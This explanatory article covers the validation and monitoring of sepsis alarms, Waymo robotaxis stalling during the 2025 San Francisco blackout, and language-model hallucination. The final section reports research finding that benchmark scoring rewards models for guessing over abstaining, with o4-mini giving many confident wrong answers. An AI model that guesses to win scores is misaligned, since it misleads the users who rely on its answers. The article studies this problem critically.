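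Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke Health in North Carolina, kept its accuracy at another health system, Summa Health. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 emergency department encounters there. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites, a much narrower range than the first Epic model's.

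However, emergency departments are also where Epic's second version does best. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.18 to 0.25 for Sepsis Watch, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.24 for Epic's second version. This area is roughly the average share of alarms that are true across all thresholds. The patients and definitions differ, so these results can't show which model is better, but both would raise many false alarms.

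### The same alarm with fewer septic patients

Suppose a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis installs the first Epic model with Michigan's threshold, and the sensitivity and specificity stay at 33% and 83%. If $\pi$ is the share of patients with sepsis, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.33\,\pi}{0.33\,\pi + 0.17\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| Per 10,000 patients | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
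|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 700 | 200 |
| True alarms | 231 | 66 |
| False alarms | 1,581 | 1,666 |
| Alarms that are true | 12.7% | 3.8% |

Staff would examine about 26 patients, instead of 8, to find one with sepsis. The number of alarms falls by about 4%, from 1,812 to 1,732, so a hospital that only counts alarms would hardly notice the change.

This calculation assumes label shift, meaning that only the share of sick patients changes, as with winter flu. Real hospitals differ in more ways. At MetroHealth only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, yet 20% of the second version's alarms were true because its specificity there was 96%. With Michigan's specificity of 83%, about 6% would have been true. A hospital therefore can't predict its false alarms from its sepsis rate alone and has to measure them.

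### Testing and adjusting the alarm before anyone sees it

In a silent trial, the model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. Patel and colleagues recommend a silent trial as the minimum before any hospital uses such a tool. Mass General Brigham trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023, then ran it silently from March to August 2024. A silent trial produces records that the alarm has not influenced, which the hospital can't get once staff start acting on alerts.

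The hospital can then use the results for recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match how often sepsis occurs locally. If $p$ is the original risk and $p'$ the corrected one, a common method fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first number raises or lowers all the risks, and the second, $b$, spreads them out or pulls them together. If only the sepsis rate has changed, $b$ is 1 and the correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new odds of sepsis to the old. When the rate falls from 7% to 2%, that ratio is 0.27, and a predicted risk of 30% becomes about 10%.

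Recalibration with a positive $b$ keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. If the model ranks patients badly, the hospital has to retrain or replace it. Epic recommends training the second version on at least 35,000 local encounters.

The next step is to set the threshold by the cost of each kind of error. If missing a septic patient costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, an alert is worthwhile when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which means

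$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing a case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert staff when a patient's risk exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. This rule works only if the predicted risks are calibrated. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from Epic's second version does not mean a 60% risk.

The same weighting, in which one true alarm is worth ten false ones, can also show whether a hospital should use the alarm. In the hospital with 7% sepsis, the 231 true alarms are worth 2,310 false ones. The alarm produces only 1,581 false ones there, so the hospital gains from using it. In the hospital with 2% sepsis, the 66 true alarms are worth 660 false ones, but the alarm produces 1,666, so that hospital would be better off without it.

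Deciding how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case takes judgment. A false alarm may take a nurse a few minutes or lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and a true alarm doesn't help if the doctor was about to start treatment anyway. When Dutta and colleagues repeated the calculation for many possible ratios of these harms, the second version was useful only if false alarms did little harm compared with missed cases. A hospital also can't copy another's threshold, because the score needed to catch 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory.

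### How treatment changes the alarm's own record

Once staff act on alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without the alerts, so the alarm can look better or worse than it is.

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if an organ began to fail around the time clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the false alarm counts as a true one. An alert can also lead to early antibiotics that cure an infection before it harms any organ. That patient never meets the definition, so the useful alarm counts as false.

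For example, suppose that 40 of 100 patients with alerts would become septic without early treatment. Treatment prevents 20 of these cases, and extra tests and antibiotics turn 15 of the 60 false alarms into recorded sepsis. The records then show 35 true alarms, which is close to 40, but the labels are wrong for 35 patients (the 20 prevented cases and the 15 false alarms). A model retrained on these records would learn to give low scores to patients like the 20 whose sepsis was prevented.

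Alerts seem to change treatment. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a different alarm in two children's emergency departments. After alerts began, septic children received their first dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The benefit to patients is hard to measure for a similar reason. In reply to the 2024 Michigan study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using its model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44%. Dutta and colleagues point out that this figure comes from a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis from billing codes. Greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. If 20 of 100 septic patients die, and the hospital then also records 50 milder cases, 2 of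 them fatal, the death rate falls from 20% to under 15% even though no additional patients survive.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the results and say there is no standard solution. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the second version went live, and all four health systems had already used the first version in the same way. This offers some reassurance, but the two kinds of error can cancel out in the total, and the earlier rates already reflected alerts from the old model.

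A hospital could get a much clearer answer by withholding alerts from a random sample of patients and comparing their outcomes with those of other patients, but doctors may refuse if they believe the alarm saves lives. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals relied on them for patient care. Without such a comparison, doctors can review a random sample of charts, including those of patients who had no alert, and judge who had sepsis. They should do so without seeing the scores.

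### Monitoring, withdrawal and updates

Drift is a gradual or sudden loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change. To catch it early, a hospital can monitor the model's inputs, such as patients' ages, the share of missing blood counts and the spread of scores. These are available immediately and can show that a laboratory has changed its units. They may not show a change in how the inputs relate to sepsis, so the hospital also has to check how many septic patients the alarm caught before doctors acted, how many alarms were true, and whether the predicted risks still match the observed rates.

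Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of their silent trial and found no drift, but the trial lasted less than six months. Smaller hospitals need to measure performance over periods longer than a week because they have fewer septic patients. If a hospital has 50 septic patients a month and the alarm catches 60% of them on average, the monthly figure can vary from 46% to 74% by chance alone.

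The hospital should also decide before launch when it will switch the alarm off. If it considers one true alarm worth ten false ones, it could stop the alerts after two consecutive quarters in which chart reviews find that fewer than one alarm in eleven was true. It should stop them immediately if a data feed breaks. Nurses would then return to their ordinary screening, while the model kept running without sending alerts so that staff could test a corrected version.

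An update can introduce new errors, so regulators want evidence that the changed model still works. The US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance on such updates in December 2024. A manufacturer applying to market an AI medical device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, including ones that adapt the model to a particular hospital, without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

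## Robotaxis that all asked for help in a blackout

A fallback is what a system does when it can't safely carry on as normal. When a hospital switches off a sepsis alarm, for example, nurses go back to their ordinary screening. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its fallback is often to stop and ask a remote worker for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many robotaxis to do this at about the same time. While they waited, some blocked junctions, buses and emergency vehicles.

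The cars belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, stopping and then crossing in turn. Sometimes the software also asks a remote worker to confirm that the way is clear, and the car waits for the answer, so these checks depend on a quick reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced them as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

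### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Fortune reported that a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. The fullest accounts of what the robotaxis did are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January. The city responded two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also presents the views of the fire, police and emergency departments. The 4 pm statement and the mayor's messages in this timeline come from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

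| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that its service is continuing. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down. |
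| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters leave for a second fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine. |
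| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis. |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear. |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. The company says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation was already in an emergency crew's way three and a half hours before the suspension, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the company's account, because the city doesn't say why the car had stopped.

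### Two sets of figures

Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 such cases. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

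Some officials have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars that stopped. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and state legislator Lori Wilson said over a thousand in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters. The area had 829 cars, which stopped just under twice each on average.

The count of 1,593 stops doesn't show how much Waymo added to the congestion. It includes stops for traffic jams and for other people's erratic driving, as the company points out. A two-minute stop also counts the same as a forty-minute one, and the filing gives no figure for an ordinary Saturday for comparison. Three weeks before the filing, Waymo refused to give even the total, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. When the city replied, it still had no access to the length and location of the stops.

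The city identified 42 reported incidents with robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

SFMTA thinks its records miss many incidents because employees were too busy to write them down. But the comparison with the previous Saturday could overstate the robotaxis' role. Calls to 911 rose by 43% that day, mostly for other reasons, and people may have reported cars they would have driven around in normal traffic. The records don't show how much of the delay dark signals would have caused without the robotaxis.

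Some of the figures don't match. The city lists sources for its 42 incidents that add up to 45, perhaps because two sources reported the same incident in a few cases. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. The ambulance incident is the clearest case of harm because the city has times for the dispatch and both calls, though it doesn't report what happened to the patient.

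### Stopping safely or carrying on

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should work. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a ruling proposed to the Commission, quotes a California regulation that mentions geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. By Waymo's account, a dark traffic signal in San Francisco was inside the domain, since the cars had a rule for it. But that rule sometimes required a remote worker, and a domain defined by map, speeds and weather leaves out how many other cars are waiting for the same worker. Baker's proposal would make more companies publish their domains, but the listed conditions all describe a single car's surroundings.

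If a car can't continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, normally at a standstill, that keeps the risk of a crash low. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the engineering standard behind the term needs a minimum requirement for what counts as one. A car stopped in the middle of a junction is still in the way, unlike one parked at the kerb.

Smith, a legal scholar, relates this to the levels engineers use to classify automated driving. At level 4 a car handles its own fallback, while at level 3 it relies on a person to step in. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help, he would call it level 4. If it just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better description.

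Instead of stopping, a system can continue in a reduced mode. A lift can stop between floors, and its passengers are usually safe until somebody comes, but an aeroplane that loses an engine has to keep flying on the others. A robotaxi can often either stop or continue. In a blackout it could cross dark junctions slowly without asking for help, choose a route that avoids them, or drive to the nearest place where it can park. Each of these carries some risk of a collision that waiting would avoid, so the company has to weigh that risk against the harm of blocking the road, which grows with the number of cars that stop.

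### Why a cautious stop can be safe for one car and harmful for a fleet

One car that waits half a minute at a junction barely inconveniences other people, and the check may prevent a serious crash. A company that tests its cars one at a time would therefore find the rule sensible. But the rule causes problems when the same event gives many cars a reason to stop.

In an invented fleet of 800 cars, each car has a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment, so on average eight need it. If their problems are independent, the chance that more than 20 need help at once is below one in 10,000, and a team of 20 remote workers seems more than enough. If a blackout raises every car's chance to 20%, about 160 need help at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many parts fail together, like the property crash that ruins all four of a bank's borrowers. The earlier calculation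 was correct for independent problems but did not apply to a blackout.

A second invented example shows how quickly the wait can grow. Suppose that 50 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so the team can clear 100 requests a minute. At 95 randomly timed requests a minute, the average wait is a matter of seconds. Now let 130 arrive each minute. If $\lambda$ is the number arriving per minute, $\mu$ the number the team can clear, and $t$ the time in minutes since the surge began, the backlog $B$ and the wait $W$ for a new request are

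$$B = (\lambda - \mu)\,t, \qquad W = \frac{B}{\mu}.$$

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the backlog if arrivals fall to 70 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 900 | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 55 | 1,650 | 16.5 minutes | 55 minutes |

The surge in San Francisco also lasted about 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service, but the other numbers are made up. A waiting car has only one request open, so a backlog of 1,650 would need at least 1,650 cars, and Waymo had half that many in the area.

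In a smaller fleet, the queue stops growing on its own. If 800 cars each ask for help once in every five minutes of driving, 160 requests a minute arrive at first. Waiting cars can't ask again, so the queue levels off when 300 are waiting and the other 500 send 100 requests a minute. Each car then waits three minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage, and more than a third of the fleet is stationary at any moment.

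Real queues can be worse, because a stationary car may block the ones behind it. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. Workers who answer requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while the car blocking it is still waiting for help. Smith also pointed out that remote help fails completely if the power cut takes down the mobile network, and that a car's software might reject every suggestion the worker makes. He was speculating about the causes. Waymo's explanation was a backlog of requests, which fits a queue better than a network failure or rejected suggestions.

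Waiting for confirmation is a kind of abstention. Developers of language models mostly consider how to score abstentions, and theorists who study learners that can ask for help try to limit how often the learners ask. For a robotaxi, the time until somebody answers also matters, because the car takes up road space while it waits.

### Waymo's fixes and its critics

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason the signals are dark and lets them cross with fewer requests. In the invented queue, an alert that led to action after ten minutes would leave 300 requests waiting instead of 1,650. Cutting the requests by 23% would stop the backlog from growing.

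The second fix gives up some of the caution the checks provided. Waymo's main evidence that its cars can manage is the 7,000 dark signals they crossed, but it hasn't said how often a remote worker first confirmed that the way was clear. Both fixes are also specific to blackouts. An earthquake could stop the cars for other reasons, such as rubble on the road, and marking the region as dark would not help with those.

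Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have problems. The city's evidence partly supports him, since reports peaked after the suspension, and a backlog takes time to clear even when no new trips begin. But the outage had also closed a railway station, so suspending service earlier would have made it harder for some people to travel.

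Koopman also said that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. The backup would have to be independent of the first remote team, because extra workers in the same building and on the same network could fail at the same time.

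The city had a smaller version of the hotline problem during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called Waymo five times, for 38 minutes in total, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. SFMTA now wants the state to require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies about the plans, give the agencies data on stops, take part in exercises, and update the plans when they add cars or areas. Waymo replied to the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the proceeding needed to address.

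In March 2026, Waymo apologised at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors. It said it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars or how long the stationary cars had blocked traffic. People outside the company would need that ratio, and the time a worker takes to handle each request, to estimate how large a surge the team could handle.

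### New rules and later failures

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles themselves, adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main changes. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and report when their cars become immobilised. If emergency officials close off an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The rules also set standards for remote workers and let the DMV limit fleet size when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

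The 30-second rule directly addresses the hours dispatchers spent on hold. The two-minute rule is weaker than it sounds, because a company can meet it by sending the instruction in time even if the car is stuck in traffic. A limit on fleet size, like a bank's cap on exposure, restricts how many cars can block the streets whatever the cause, but it also takes away useful rides on ordinary days.

SB 1246, a state bill, would require companies to move an obstructing car within 5 minutes of detecting the problem if the car can drive, and within 30 if it needs a tow truck or staff on site, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In the invented queue, the wait for an answer passes 5 minutes about 17 minutes into the surge, so a company would have to act before then. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, wrote in August that the bill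 was awaiting a vote in the Assembly. He lobbies for the state's cities, which support it.

The Utilities Commission has moved more slowly on emergencies. The ruling Baker proposed in September deals with operating domains, exemptions, suspended permits, airports and unusual vehicle designs, but its list of issues does not include emergency plans. In August the Commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

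Three days after the DMV's emergency rules took effect, Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam, during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, robotaxis blocked traffic on flooded streets in two parts of the city, and Waymo suspended its Bay Area service the same day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). Both events suggest that robotaxis have trouble with more than dark signals, though neither has figures as detailed as those for the blackout.

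Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake and driven on where they shouldn't have. On 11 November the DMV barred them from California's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Ten days later, Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported a recall to correct how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. There is no evidence that the changes after the blackout caused these problems, but they show that making cars less hesitant is dangerous unless the cars can also recognise where they mustn't drive.

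### Crash rates and blocked roads

Waymo's cars are having fewer crashes per million miles, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company also put many more cars on the road. The analysis is independent of Waymo, but the trend compares the company with its own past, so it doesn't establish how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo says its cars have fewer crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags than people do, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

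A fleet could behave as the robotaxis did in the blackout and still have a low crash rate. A car that waits at a junction may well avoid a collision, and a 40-minute delay to an ambulance doesn't count as a crash. The rate is also an average over many millions of miles, most of them driven on days when remote workers have time to answer. To judge how a fleet behaves on its worst days, regulators would need to know how many minutes its cars blocked the road on each of those days. The immobilisation reports that the DMV now requires could provide these figures if they include the length of each stop.

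## Language models that may say "I don't know"

When a language model declines to answer a question, its user only has to look elsewhere, whereas a robotaxi that waits for an answer blocks the road. Looking elsewhere is often better than believing a wrong answer, yet most tests that developers use to compare models give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer.

Results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of about 4,000 short factual questions, show how much this scoring can hide. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the results for two of the company's smaller models. The last row of the table is derived from the others.

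| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If the scoring deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would come first.

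OpenAI published the comparison alongside the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood. They argue that pretraining makes some hallucinations unavoidable at that stage, and that the usual scoring then discourages developers from removing them.

### Why pretraining produces errors

In pretraining, developers fit a base model to a large collection of text until the model's probabilities match those of the text. A base model would produce some falsehoods even if the text contained none.

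Einstein's birthday appears many times in a language model's training text, but the birthday of someone known only from an obituary may appear once. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text of the same kind would concern people whose birthdays the training text never mentions. A base model that imitates the text will state such birthdays about as often, with one chance in 365 of getting each one right. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

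Their general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. Someone mixes true training statements and random false ones in equal parts, and accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements this test sorts wrongly, the probability that the model produces a falsehood satisfies

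$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text. It is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve the fit.

The proof bounds each of the test's two kinds of mistake and adds the results. The test accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of false statements it accepts is at most the total probability that the model produces one of them. The true statements it rejects make up a share of the training text that exceeds the share of all rejected statements in the model's output by at most $\delta$. Those rejected statements in the output are false, except for true ones with a total probability of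 at most $|V|/|E|$.

The version for birthdays also subtracts a correction for chance, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the correction is 0.90, which is too large to guarantee any minimum error rate. With 100 million, it is about 0.015, so if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data and $\delta$ is zero, the error rate is at least about 18%.

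*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counted as facts only statements from the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 version allows any division of plausible statements into true and false, but still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors in real text probably raise the model's error rate.

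Some hallucinations have other causes, such as poor reasoning. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted one. Better reasoning can fix that mistake, but it can't supply a fact the model has no way to work out, such as a stranger's birthday.

The bound also doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, because it doesn't imitate the distribution of ordinary text.

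### Why the usual scoring rewards a guess

Developers train a base model further to make it useful and accurate, and they judge the result largely by benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining.

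Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose putting a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays when

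$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The term $-pt$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves $p > t$.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 0.6 confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At a confidence of 0.8, it would gain 0.2 on average and should answer. Hospitals can set the threshold for a sepsis alarm in the same way, by weighing a missed case against a false alarm.

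With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −51. With a penalty of 3 points, they would score −56 and −201. A program that always abstained would score zero and beat both, though nobody had told either model about a penalty.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that the few existing benchmarks for hallucination can't outweigh the many leaderboards that reward guessing. They therefore want developers of established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to add confidence thresholds.

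Letting a language model search the web reduces hallucinations, but when the search finds nothing useful, a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing over saying "I don't know".

Choosing the penalty is harder, because a wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz. The researchers accept that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating them makes the scoring fair, because one model can then be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model.

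Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is entirely invented, and a useful answer may express doubt without declining the question. Kalai and colleagues concede this but defend the three categories as an improvement on right and wrong alone.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a plausible explanation of why hallucinations persist, but it reports no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and the model then guessed less. The SimpleQA results also suggest that companies can build models that abstain without waiting for new benchmarks, since gpt-5-thinking-mini already abstained on half of the questions. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would still rank it below o4-mini, which is the incentive to guess that the paper criticizes.

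Better reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend more time reasoning, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help these models identify questions they can't answer. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of questions.

### How to read a model's confidence

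A threshold is useful only if someone can estimate $p$. The most direct estimate comes from the model's token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question with options numbered 1 to 4, the probabilities of those four tokens show how strongly the model favours each option.

These probabilities may need a large correction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied temperature scaling to GPT-4o and found that a temperature of 4.1 fitted best. At that temperature, a split of 99% to 1% between two options becomes about 75% to 25%. In free text, different wordings of the same answer also split the probability, so a low probability for one sentence may not mean low confidence in the fact.

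Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that stated confidence is largely unrelated to accuracy. It also finds that models represent stated confidence and calibration along separate directions in their internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow correctness more closely.

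Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

Counting identical answers exaggerates disagreement when the wording varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues addressed this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method groups sampled answers by meaning and then calculates the entropy of the groups:

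$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. Suppose a model answers a question about a painter's birthplace ten times. It writes "Lyon" four times, "He was born in Lyon" three times, "Lyon, France" twice and "Paris" once. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping by meaning leaves nine answers for Lyon and one for Paris, which gives only 0.47 bits.

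If the painter was born in Nice, however, the low entropy is misleading, since answers that are always the same have an entropy of zero even when they are all wrong. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* warns that asking a question repeatedly measures a model's confidence in itself, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a simple formula that predicts the model's confidence from those activations. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe explained 58% of the variation in corrected token confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The probe was much worse at identifying correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

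### What happens when researchers change the confidence

In a *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Kumaran and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, examined whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain. They made SimpleQA questions multiple-choice, with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline.

For Gemma, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. It strongly preferred its answer to abstaining on 25 of them, and weakly on the other 25. They subtracted the average activations on the weak-preference questions from those on the strong-preference questions, then added the difference to the model's activations on 500 other questions to raise its confidence. Subtracting the difference lowered its confidence.

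Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The table shows the strongest changes in each direction, with the shares of right and wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

| Confidence | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Raised | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence alone. The researchers selected the questions partly by the probability of the fifth option, so the difference may also include a tendency to choose or avoid that option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the change in the fifth option's probability, which is very close to the outcome they want to explain.

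The table also shows that a model can act on its confidence without gaining much accuracy. Raising Gemma's confidence added about as many right answers as wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 point, the two versions would score almost the same, 6 and 7 points per 100 questions. Gemma's token confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62, so by abstaining it withheld right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

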